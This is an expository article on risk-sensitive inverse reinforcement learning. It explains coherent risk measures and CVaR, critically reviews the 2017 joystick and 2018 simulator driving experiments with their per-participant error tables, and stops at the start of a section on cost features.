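# Driving and robot experiments that test risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

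## What was assumed about demonstrators before 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used in robotics and machine learning to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes good behaviour from a given reward or cost. IRL takes recordings of a person driving, walking or guiding a robot, and looks for the cost function that would make those actions the right ones. Most IRL methods assume that people judge an uncertain cost by its average. Risk-sensitive IRL drops this assumption. In 2017 and 2018 a group of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, tested it in two driving experiments, each with ten participants who followed an erratic car on a screen.

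Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the basic problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They called this degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, the paper behind the 2017 experiment, say that the advantage of IRL over copying a person's actions is that preferences carry over to situations the person never demonstrated.

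A risk-neutral driver judges an action with an uncertain result by its expected cost alone. Suppose such a driver is following a car that will brake with probability 0.3. A short gap has a cost of 1 if the car ahead does not brake and 10 if it does. A long gap leaves the driver further behind in either case and has a cost of 4 without braking and 5 with it. The expected cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 for the short gap and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 for the long gap, so the driver keeps the short gap.

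### The Boltzmann choice rule

No real driver picks the cheaper action every time, so IRL methods usually add noise. The common recipe is the Boltzmann rule, under which cheaper actions are exponentially likelier. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(-\beta\, Q(s,a)).$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly differences in cost affect the person's choice. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the lowest-cost action approaches 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the same rule with rewards instead of costs, so it has no minus sign.

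With $\beta = 1$, the rule predicts that the driver will choose the short gap about 65 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 5$, about 95 per cent. No value of $\beta$ brings this below 50 per cent, so the rule cannot describe a driver who mostly keeps the long gap unless the analyst changes the costs. A risk-neutral driver would prefer the long gap if the cost of braking at close quarters rose from 10 to more than 12. In IRL the costs are usually unknown, so a risk-neutral fit will tend to raise this cost, and the analyst will read the driver's caution as a stronger dislike of near misses.

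Maximum-entropy IRL is a popular method built on this kind of noise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes that drivers choose. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce a driver's average habits, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those habits and gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips kept back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that applied the Boltzmann rule one action at a time and 72.4 per cent for a model that used travel time alone.

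*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes maximum-entropy IRL as equivalent to treating people as Boltzmann-rational. That is close enough for most purposes, but Ziebart and colleagues carefully distinguished the two. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action Boltzmann rule splits the probability equally at the first turn, so the route that branches off alone gets half.

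Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as deterministic, so that a given turn always leads to the same street. Choices in such a world cannot reveal an attitude to risk. For random worlds they offered an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This approximation favours risk, because it weights an action by the average of the exponentiated reward, and the exponential function magnifies good luck more than bad. Given a choice between a sure reward of 0 and a fair coin toss for plus or minus 1, it assigns the coin toss a probability of about 61 per cent. The action-by-action rule assigns each option 50 per cent, as risk neutrality requires, so it is the better baseline for judging whether a later model improves on risk-neutral IRL.

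*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes a reasonable argument for the Boltzmann rule by deriving it for a person who accepts results within some tolerable error of the best. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the ways such a person might choose, and $\beta$ falls as the tolerated error grows. However, the constraint is on expected reward, so it does not account for a special dislike of the worst outcomes.

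The more damaging objection is that people err systematically rather than at random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) cites earlier work in which people repeated the same kinds of suboptimal action, which distorted any inference that treated those actions as noise. A driver who hangs back every time the car ahead might brake is systematic in this way. Even so, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms still assume that the observed person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or, similarly, a maximiser of causal entropy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the maximum-entropy method.

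### Risk and ambiguity

Economists have long represented caution with expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944. In this theory, a person applies a function to each possible cost and averages the results. For example, a driver who averages squared costs gets 30.7 for the short gap and 18.7 for the long one, so the driver keeps the long gap.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2018) reject this repair in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, the paper behind the 2018 experiment. Laboratory experiments going back to Allais in 1953 contradict expected utility theory's predictions about risky choices. Singh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Rabin (2000), which shows that under the theory, even slight aversion to risk over moderate costs implies an unrealistically strong aversion over large ones. This is a problem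 for a model of driving, where costs range from losing a little ground to a collision. They also object that the theory treats known and unknown probabilities alike.

The standard illustration is a pair of urns that Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. When a red ball pays ten dollars, people overwhelmingly prefer to draw from Urn 1. When a black ball pays ten dollars instead, they still prefer Urn 1. If a person had one definite probability in mind for red in Urn 2, the first choice would imply that it is below one half and the second that it is above. No utility curve removes this contradiction, because the only payoffs are ten dollars and nothing, so the choices should depend only on the probabilities.

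Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities risky and one with unknown probabilities ambiguous. Urn 1 involves risk alone, and Urn 2 adds ambiguity. The choices make sense for a person who considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favourable of them. Let the share of red in Urn 2 lie anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A bet on red is then worth three dollars at worst, and so is a bet on black, while Urn 1 offers five dollars in both cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler made a formal theory of this in 1989. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison by Hey and others (2010) in which it outperformed several competing models, though only for one-off decisions. (Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more than gains, is a different repair.)

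Driving is closer to Urn 2 than to Urn 1, because a driver knows that the car ahead may brake but not how probable that is. In their model, Singh and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows how the vehicle responds and which disturbances (random events the demonstrator must cope with) can occur, but not how probable each one is.

### Coherent risk measures

The replacement for expected cost came from finance. A risk measure is any rule $\rho$ that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number, such as its expected value or its worst possible value. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have and called measures with all four coherent. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain the properties with an imaginary agency that requires a deposit of $\rho(Z)$ before it lets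 a robot operate.

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A robot that never costs more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$ for any constant $a$. A fixed fee raises the deposit by the amount of the fee.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100 and changes nothing else.
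- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two robots together need no more than the two separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

Some widely used measures fail these conditions. Roboticists often add the variance of the cost to its mean. Majumdar and Pavone give a case with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is better in one outcome and equal in the rest. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second. The measure breaks monotonicity because it penalises the cost of 1 for being far from the average.

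Artzner and colleagues also proved a representation theorem, on which the later experiments depend. With finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when one can write it as

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a compact convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes. This set is the risk envelope. A person with a coherent risk measure acts as if the most unfavourable distribution in the envelope were the true one, and which distribution that is may depend on the action under consideration. It is the reasoning of the cautious gambler at Urn 2, with costs in place of winnings.

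A larger envelope represents a more cautious person. Let $p$ be the actual distribution of outcomes. If $\mathcal{P} = \{p\}$, there is only one distribution to maximise over, and the person is risk-neutral. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the whole probability simplex, which contains every possible distribution over the outcomes, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst outcome, so the person considers only that one. Sets between these extremes represent intermediate attitudes, so an analyst can learn a person's attitude to risk by estimating a set, without first choosing a formula for that attitude.

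Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the best-known coherent measure after the expected value. It is the mean cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For finitely many outcomes its envelope contains every distribution $q$ with

$$q(i) \le \frac{p(i)}{\alpha} \quad \text{for each outcome } i.$$

The bound follows from the definition. Averaging over the worst $\alpha$ of cases means taking probability from the costliest outcome downwards until the total reaches $\alpha$. Outcome $i$ contributes at most $p(i)$, and dividing by $\alpha$ makes the amounts sum to one. At $\alpha = 1$, only $p$ satisfies the bound, so CVaR equals the expected value. Once $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of the rarest outcome, every distribution over the outcomes satisfies the bound, so CVaR equals the worst case.

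At $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight on braking in the driver's choice between the two gaps can rise from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Braking is the costlier outcome for both gaps, so the maximum gives it the full 0.6. The short gap then has a cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the long gap has a cost of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. This driver therefore keeps the long gap, while the risk-neutral driver, with the same costs and the same car ahead, keeps the short one.

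| $\alpha$ | Weight on braking | Short gap | Long gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | short |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 4.375 | 4.375 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 | long |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 10 | 5 | long |

A common shortcut for this calculation averages all costs at or above the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, but Singh and colleagues state it only for continuous distributions, and it gives the wrong value here. For the short gap at $\alpha = 0.5$, the quantile is 1 and no cost falls below it, so the shortcut averages every cost and gives 3.7. Majumdar and Pavone's general formula gives 6.4.

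In the same example, an analyst using IRL who knows the costs, assumes CVaR and sees the driver keep the long gap can infer only that $\alpha$ is at most 0.8. Choices in other situations would narrow the range but would not show why the driver gives braking so much weight. One driver may know that the probability of braking is 0.3 and focus on the worst half of cases. Another may not know the probability and allow for any value up to 0.6. Both keep the long gap, and both have the same envelope. Singh and colleagues count it as a strength that a single model covers risk and ambiguity. It probably is a strength for predicting the next action, but it makes it harder to show that drivers are averse to risk in particular.

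The arguments for the four axioms do not establish whether people obey them. Artzner and colleagues were concerned with financial risks and the rules of regulators. Majumdar and Pavone were concerned with how robots should assess risk, and they assumed costs in money. They also doubted whether subadditivity suits low-level control. If a humanoid robot's cost is the sum of a posture error and a gaze error, the robot cannot do the two tasks separately, and it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean. The same difficulty seems to apply to a driver who trades distance against the danger of a collision. Coherence is best treated here as a modelling assumption, to be judged by how well it predicts what people do.

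### Earlier studies with people

Little of this had reached IRL by 2017. The nearest work with human subjects was in neuroeconomics, which studies economic choices together with brain activity. According to Singh and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues (2005) scanned people's brains while they made decisions under risk and ambiguity, and described their aversion to each with parametric utility functions and weighted probabilities. Shen and colleagues (2014) did something similar with a sequential investment task. Their risk measure was a utility-based shortfall, which derives the risk of a gamble from a utility function. They chose this measure in advance and, according to Majumdar and colleagues, estimated only the parameters of the utility model, so they would have fitted the same kind of model even to someone whose attitude to risk it could not describe.

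Researchers had also applied IRL to drivers several times, usually assuming that drivers minimize expected cost. Singh and colleagues mention one exception, a 2016 study by Sadigh and others that described each driver by a single number for aggressiveness. Such a number can distinguish drivers who like short gaps from those who like long ones. But the model did not include probabilities, so it cannot explain why a driver would close the gap when the chance of braking falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

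Singh and colleagues call all these models quite limited. The description is fair for their purpose, because none of these studies had put a person at the controls of a vehicle, exposed them to random hazards, and fitted a general risk measure to their driving. But Singh and colleagues were presenting a more flexible model of their own, and the brain-imaging studies were not meant to predict how anyone would steer.

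## The 2017 experiment: following an erratic car with a joystick

Majumdar and colleagues presented the first of the two driving experiments at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2017. Ten participants steered with a joystick, and the car ahead began a new, randomly chosen manoeuvre every two seconds. The researchers fitted a risk envelope to one minute of each person's driving, used it to predict another minute, and compared its prediction errors with those of a risk-neutral model.

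### The game

The leading car had a normal speed of 20 metres per second. Every two seconds, the computer randomly chose one of five manoeuvres, which the car continued until the next choice.

| Leader's manoeuvre | Change from normal velocity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | none | 0.65 |
| Speed up | 5 m/s faster | 0.025 |
| Slow down | 7.5 m/s slower | 0.025 |
| Drift to one side | 2.5 m/s sideways | 0.2 |
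| Drift to the other side | 2.5 m/s sideways | 0.1 |

The joystick's position directly set the velocity of the participant's car, up to 10 metres per second above or below the normal speed and up to 5 metres per second sideways. The car had no momentum, so a full pull on the joystick immediately slowed it to 10 metres per second, below the leader's lowest speed of 12.5. The leader's slow-downs were therefore dangerous only until the participant responded. While the leader drove at its lowest speed and the participant stayed at normal speed, the gap shrank by 0.75 metres every tenth of a second.

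Majumdar and colleagues told participants to follow the leader, described as an "erratic driver", as closely as possible along the road and, less importantly, to match its sideways position. A bar on the screen showed a score that depended linearly on the following distance. The researchers said that the score would add up over time and that passing the leader would bring "significant penalties". They described the five manoeuvres and the two-second rhythm but did not reveal the probabilities. A second bar counted down to the next draw.

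Each session lasted five minutes. The leader drove steadily for the first two minutes so that participants could get used to the joystick, then made random manoeuvres for a practice minute. Participants knew that the last two minutes were the test. The researchers used one of these minutes to fit the model and held out the other, with 30 draws in each.

Majumdar and colleagues say that this setting can be seen as ambiguous, or as risky because practice gave participants a chance to estimate the probabilities. For the slow-down, ambiguity seems closer to the truth, because the practice minute was too short for anyone to learn its probability of 1 in 40. In the minute's 30 draws, the slow-down comes up 0.75 times on average, and a participant has about a 47 per cent chance of never seeing it.

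### The prepare-react model

The basic prepare-react model divides the driver's time into cycles of two seconds. Each cycle starts 0.3 seconds before a draw. In the prepare phase, which lasts until the draw, the leader is still carrying out its old manoeuvre, so the driver knows what each action will cost. The react phase covers the 1.7 seconds after the draw, and its cost depends on which manoeuvre comes up. The driver chooses a plan that minimises

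$$C_{\text{prepare}} + \rho\,(C_{\text{react}}),$$

where $\rho$ is the driver's coherent risk measure. The plan consists of one sequence of joystick movements for the prepare phase and five for the react phase, one for each manoeuvre.

The driver in this model looks only one draw ahead. To support this assumption, Majumdar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Carton and others, which found that people plan over short horizons when the future is uncertain. Majumdar's team chose 0.3 seconds because it roughly matched how participants drove, and used it for all ten.

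A simplified calculation shows why the leader's rare slow-down matters so much in the prepare phase. Consider only the moment after the draw, and let the driver's penalty be $a$ for each metre behind the leader and $b$ for each metre in front of it. A driver right behind the leader can back off slightly in advance, which adds a penalty of $a$ per metre if the leader does not slow down and avoids a penalty of $b$ per metre if it does. A risk-neutral driver who knows the probabilities backs off only if $0.025\,b > 0.975\,a$, so $b$ must be more than 39 times $a$. If the driver's risk envelope lets the weight on a slow-down rise to 0.5, backing off is worthwhile whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

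To back off just before the draw, drivers also had to know when it would come, so the countdown was essential. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without it, cautious participants might have kept a large but constant distance instead of repeatedly falling back and closing up. The countdown probably made the experiment more informative, because a gap that opens before each draw and closes afterwards must be related to the draw, while a constant long gap could just reflect a preference for long gaps. However, a risk-neutral driver with a very high cost of passing would also fall back before each draw and close up afterwards. Drivers on real roads don't get a countdown to when the car ahead will brake, so this behaviour, the most striking in the experiment, may not carry over to them.

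### From driving to a risk envelope

The researchers had to infer both the driver's costs and the driver's risk envelope from the same minute of driving. They assumed that the cost at each moment is a weighted sum of four features. With $y$ for the distance to the leader along the road, $x$ for the sideways distance and $u$ for the joystick input along the road, these are

- $x^2$, the penalty for being out of line with the leader;
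- $(u_k - u_{k-1})^2$, the penalty for sudden joystick movements;
- $\log(1 + e^{10y}) - \log 2$, which rises almost linearly as the driver falls further behind;
- $\log(1 + e^{-10y}) - \log 2$, which rises almost linearly once the driver has passed the leader.

The last two have separate weights, so passing the leader can have a much higher cost than lagging behind. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Fixing their sum doesn't restrict the model, because a coherent risk measure ranks actions in the same order when all costs are multiplied by the same positive number.

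The fitting begins with the react phases. After a draw, the driver can see what the leader is doing and has nothing to guess until the next cycle. Attitude to risk should therefore not affect the response, and ordinary IRL can find the weights. Majumdar and colleagues used a method that Englert and Toussaint published in 2015, which looks for weights under which the observed movements satisfy the mathematical conditions for an optimum. A risk-neutral fit tends to explain caution by overestimating the cost of an accident. Estimating the costs from the react phases avoids this problem, because caution about the next draw should have no effect there.

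It works only if the react phases contain the necessary information. The feature for passing the leader is almost flat when the driver is well behind. Even at a gap of one metre, its slope is only about 1/22,000 of what it is far in front of the leader. A participant who never comes close in the react phase therefore reveals almost nothing about the cost of passing, which is presumably the cost a cautious driver has in mind.

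Each two-second epoch shows the driver's response to only one manoeuvre, but the driver's preparation depends on the expected cost of all five. The researchers next used the weights to compute the lowest-cost response to each of the other four manoeuvres from the driver's position at the draw. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method therefore depends heavily on how well it recovers the cost function. Errors in the weights affect all four computed responses, and through them the risk envelope.

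(Majumdar and colleagues also describe a way to infer costs and risk together. The conditions for an optimum then contain products of an unknown weight and an unknown probability. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the problem linear again. Singh and colleagues later noted a drawback, which is that the solution need not split back into one set of weights and one set of probabilities. The driving results do not use this method.)

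#### How one demonstration cuts the simplex

The researchers start with the whole probability simplex, so any distribution over the five manoeuvres could belong to the driver's envelope. In each epoch, they remove some of these distributions using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. At the best action, a small movement of the joystick in either direction brings no improvement. For a driver who minimises the worst expected cost, this means that the envelope contains at least one distribution under which the expected cost has zero slope at the observed action and equals the driver's worst-case cost.

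The analyst does not know which distribution this is, but can find the costliest candidate in the whole simplex. Let $g$ list the costs of the observed action under each manoeuvre, and let $\nabla_u g$ describe how these costs change with a small movement of the joystick. For a single decision, the analyst solves

$$\tau' = \max_{v}\; g^{\top} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\nabla_u g)^{\top} v = 0,$$

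where $v$ ranges over all distributions in the simplex. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The driver's actual worst-case cost cannot be higher than $\tau'$. Any distribution under which the observed action has an expected cost above $\tau'$ therefore lies outside the envelope, and the analyst removes it. The version for the driving game adds the certain cost of the prepare phase. It also relaxes the condition when the joystick is at its limit, since a driver who is already pulling as hard as possible might have wanted to pull harder.

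Suppose the leader can only carry on or slow down, and the driver behind chooses a gap of $u$ metres. The cost is $u^2$ if the leader carries on and $(10-u)^2$ if it slows down. If the probability of slowing down is $q$, the best gap is $10q$. A gap of 3 metres is therefore best only at $q = 0.3$, where the expected cost is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21. For a driver who chooses 3 metres, any higher $q$ gives an expected cost above 21, so the analyst removes all values above 0.3. This leaves an envelope of 0 to 0.3, and a driver with that envelope would choose 3 metres, as observed.

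The values below 0.3 remain because the driver would leave a 3-metre gap whether certain that $q$ is 0.3 or allowing for anything from 0 to 0.3. The method thus aims to reproduce behaviour and is not guaranteed to recover beliefs. Singh and colleagues later proved that the remaining set predicts exactly the same actions as the true envelope if costs are strictly convex and there are infinitely many optimal decisions, spread densely over the possible situations.

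In a test on simulated decision-makers, Majumdar and colleagues found that about 20 decisions were enough to bring the estimate close to the true envelope. The simulated decision-makers never made mistakes, faced three possible disturbances and had known costs. The driving game used human subjects whose costs were unknown, and it had five manoeuvres and 30 epochs for fitting.

#### Why a cut is permanent

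Each new demonstration can only shrink the set of possible distributions, because the algorithm keeps those consistent with all the demonstrations so far and never restores one it has removed. This is correct for a driver who has one fixed envelope and always acts optimally, because any distribution inconsistent with that driver's behaviour was never in the envelope.

Majumdar and colleagues say that if a person switches from risk-averse to risk-neutral driving halfway through, their method will conclude that the person is risk-averse. In the two-manoeuvre example, a cautious driver who keeps a gap of 7 metres is balanced at $q = 0.7$, and the cut leaves only values from 0.7 to 1. If the same driver later closes up to 1 metre, the new behaviour requires $q = 0.1$. On its own, it would leave only values from 0 to 0.1, all of which the analyst has already ruled out. The published algorithm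 has no rule for such a conflict. The method would conclude that the driver is risk-averse if the early cuts stood and the later driving had no effect.

A smaller lapse can also have a lasting effect on the model's predictions. Suppose a driver keeps a 3-metre gap in 29 epochs but, through inattention, a 1-metre gap in the remaining one. That epoch reduces the range to 0 to 0.1, and from then on the model predicts a 1-metre gap. The Boltzmann rule would treat the lapse as noise. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that outliers and changes of policy are problems for future work.

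### Prediction errors

To predict the held-out minute, the researchers solved the driver's planning problem with two models. The risk-sensitive model, RS-IRL, used the inferred costs and the inferred envelope. The risk-neutral model, RN-IRL, replaced the risk measure with the expected value under the true probabilities. Neither model includes random noise in the driver's choices, so each makes a single prediction per epoch. The linear program took about 0.1 seconds per epoch on a 2015 laptop, but a prediction took one to three seconds, which is too slow to be useful during a two-second epoch.

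The error in following distance is

$$\Delta y = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{i=1}^{30} \sqrt{\sum_{k} \left(y^{\text{predicted}}_{k,i} - y^{\text{human}}_{k,i}\right)^2},$$

where $i$ counts the epochs and $k$ the steps of a tenth of a second within an epoch. The formula adds up the squared errors within an epoch instead of averaging them, so its values are larger than the typical error at any one moment. With 21 time points per epoch, dividing by about 4.6 gives the typical error in metres. An error of 6.7 in the table corresponds to roughly 1.5 metres, and one of 9.1 to roughly 2 metres.

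| Participant | RS-IRL | RN-IRL | Change with RS-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 | −26% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 | −12% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 | −15% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | −10% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | −5% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −4% |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −2% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | +15% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +107% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | −32% |
| Mean | 5.85 | 5.96 | −2% |
| Mean without participant 9 | 5.21 | 6.00 | −13% |

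Majumdar and colleagues report that RS-IRL was more accurate for eight of the ten participants, with improvements of up to 30 per cent. The count of eight is correct, but it makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Participants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 account for nearly all of the gain. The difference is 0.3 for participant 5 and 0.1 for participants 6 and 7, the smallest that the rounding can show. (The percentages and means in the table are calculated from the reported figures.)

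The count also does not reflect the size of the differences. Over all ten people, the mean error falls only from 5.96 to 5.85. The eight improvements total 7.6, but participant 9's error rises by 6.0, which cancels most of that. Without participant 9, the mean falls from 6.00 to 5.21. The paper reports no significance test for either comparison.

The leader drifted sideways in 30 per cent of epochs, but drivers were not penalised for being on one side of it rather than the other, so the researchers did not expect risk aversion in this direction. The mean error in sideways position was 2.81 for RS-IRL and 2.77 for RN-IRL. RS-IRL was more accurate for three people, less accurate for four and equally accurate for three. Its advantage appears only in the direction where a wrong guess could lead to a penalty, which makes it less likely that RS-IRL is just a more flexible model that predicts any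 kind of movement better.

Slow-downs must have been rare in the test minute too, since the expected number is again 0.75. The errors therefore mostly measure how participants positioned themselves for a hazard that did not occur, and how they moved afterwards. They are a fair test of the prepare phase, but they provide little evidence of whether the model can predict what a person does when the leader slows down.

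### Participants 1 and 8

Majumdar and colleagues describe two participants at opposite extremes. Participant 1 dropped far back shortly before each draw and closed the gap again once the new manoeuvre was clear. The inferred envelope lies almost entirely in the part of the simplex where the leader is very likely to slow down, although the true probability of this was 0.025. RN-IRL failed to predict most of this falling back and greatly underestimated the gap. RS-IRL predicted the right pattern, with an error of 6.7 compared with 9.1 for RN-IRL.

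Participant 1's driving is the strongest case for the risk-sensitive model. Participant 1 cannot simply have liked long gaps, because the gap closed as soon as the danger had passed. But the envelope does not show whether participant 1 disliked the risk or believed that slow-downs were common.

RS-IRL still tended to predict too short a gap for participant 1. The researchers suggest that this is because their model assumes drivers know exactly how fast the leader goes in each manoeuvre, whereas participants had rarely seen the slow setting in practice. Someone who imagines a sharper slow-down than the real one will fall back further. They propose adding "spurious" manoeuvres to the model, such as an even lower speed that the leader never uses. This would probably reduce the error, but it would also make the model harder to refute, because an analyst could explain almost any gap by adding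 a low enough speed.

Reaction time may also matter. In the model, the driver can respond a tenth of a second after the draw, when a slow-down has shortened the gap by 0.75 metres. A person who needs half a second to respond loses 3.75 metres and has good reason to leave more room.

Participant 8 stayed close behind the leader throughout, and the inferred envelope contains only distributions that make a slow-down very unlikely. Majumdar and colleagues call this behaviour risk-neutral and describe it as largely disregarding low-probability, high-cost events. A risk-neutral driver would not strictly disregard such events, but the label is still reasonable because RN-IRL predicted participant 8's driving well, with an error of 3.4 against 3.9 for RS-IRL. If the true envelope is a single point, RS-IRL can at best match RN-IRL, and it has to estimate that point from 30 noisy epochs.

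Participant 10's error fell from 5.7 to 3.9, the largest proportional improvement. The researchers do not describe this person's driving, so it is unclear whether the improvement reflects the same falling back and closing up seen in participant 1.

### Participant 9

For participant 9, the error of RS-IRL was about twice that of RN-IRL. The inferred envelope covered almost the entire simplex, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person may have needed more training data. Chen and colleagues cite the same case as an example of redundant demonstrations, in which new driving keeps ruling out the same parts of the simplex as earlier driving. This was part of their motivation for choosing the leader's manoeuvres more actively.

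The algorithm starts with the whole simplex, which is also the envelope of someone who considers only the worst outcome. The method therefore cannot distinguish a person it has no data on from a person who is as cautious as possible. In the two-manoeuvre example, the full range from 0 to 1 leads to a predicted gap of 5 metres for everyone, including the driver who keeps 3.

Participant 9 was probably not an extremely cautious driver. For such a driver, RS-IRL should have done well and RN-IRL should have done badly, as it did for participant 1. But the RN-IRL error for participant 9 was 5.6, slightly below average. This person's driving may have been unusually irregular, since participant 9 had the largest sideways errors under both models (4.9 for RS-IRL and 4.1 for RN-IRL). Poor estimates of the cost weights could also have led to weak cuts.

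Majumdar and colleagues call their estimate of the envelope conservative because it errs on the side of including too much. Predictions based on it may still not be cautious, because a robot that overestimates a person's envelope will expect the person to leave more room than they actually do. This could be dangerous if the robot relies on that room.

Dropping participant 9 just because the method failed there would be wrong. However, an analyst could have recognised the problem without the test data, since the size of the envelope is known after fitting. A sensible rule would be to use the risk-neutral model for anyone whose envelope still covers nearly the whole simplex. With that rule, the mean error over all ten participants would have been 5.25, about 12 per cent below the risk-neutral figure. The rule comes from looking at these same ten people, so it would need a test on new drivers.

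## The 2018 experiment: the simulator and the model of the driver

In the joystick game of 2017, the participant's car could change speed instantly, and the modelled driver planned only one draw ahead. Majumdar and colleagues left more realistic driving and planning over several draws for future work. Singh and colleagues addressed both in the second experiment, published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2018. Ten participants again followed an erratic leader, now with a steering wheel and pedals. The linear program of 2017 could not handle planning over two draws, so the researchers fitted a different model by maximum likelihood.

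### The simulator

Participants drove in Vires VTD, a commercial driving simulator, using a force-feedback steering wheel and accelerator and brake pedals. The pedals controlled the car's acceleration instead of its velocity, so a participant who came too close to the leader needed time to slow down. The leader also changed speed gradually, but Singh and colleagues do not say how hard it braked.

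Every 1.5 seconds, the computer randomly chose one of four manoeuvres for the leader: doing nothing (probability 0.3), accelerating (0.3), decelerating (0.3) or changing lanes (0.1). As in 2017, the researchers did not tell participants the probabilities, but they did describe the manoeuvres and the 1.5-second interval, and explained that the draws did not depend on anything the participant did. They told participants to follow the leader as closely as possible, both along the road and sideways, while staying behind it and avoiding collisions.

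Singh and colleagues describe the game setting as identical to the earlier one but do not mention a countdown to the next draw. A countdown would matter here too, because the model still assumes that drivers prepare at a particular moment before each draw.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's controls | joystick sets velocity | pedals set acceleration, wheel steers |
| Time between draws | 2 s | 1.5 s |
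| Leader's manoeuvres | 5 | 4 |
| Probability of a slow-down | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| Expected slow-downs per minute | 0.75 | 12 |
| Start of the prepare phase | 0.3 s before the draw | 0.7 s before the draw |
| Draws in the driver's plan | 1 | 2 |

A long gap is weaker evidence against risk neutrality in the 2018 game than in the 2017 game, because a slow-down is more likely. In the simplified calculation for the 2017 game, a risk-neutral driver backed off only if a metre in front of the leader was more than 39 times as bad as a metre behind it. With the 2018 probability of 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so nearly anyone who minds a collision should leave some room, whatever their attitude to risk. The higher probability does, however, give the models far more slow-downs to predict.

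Each session had three phases of about a minute. In the first, participants got used to the simulator. In the other two, the leader made random manoeuvres, and the researchers fitted the models to data from the second phase and tested them on the third. The fitting data seem to come from participants' first minute with the erratic leader, whereas in 2017 participants had a practice minute with it before the researchers collected any fitting data. Twelve slow-downs are enough to form a rough idea of their probability, but participants were still forming that idea during the minute to which the researchers fitted a single, fixed envelope.

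The test results cover 51 segments of 1.5 seconds, or 76.5 seconds in total, but a one-minute test phase would contain only 40 segments. Singh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The phase may have lasted longer than the round figure of one minute. The difference does not affect the comparison between the two models, because both had to predict the same segments.

All ten participants faced the same sequence of manoeuvres in each phase, so luck in the draws cannot explain differences between them. However, the experiment therefore depends on one random sequence for fitting and one for testing. A sequence of 51 draws contains about 15 decelerations on average, but 10 or 20 would not be very surprising, so the leader's actual behaviour may have differed noticeably from the probabilities in the risk-neutral model. Others can check this using the data and code that Singh and colleagues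 published.

### The cost features

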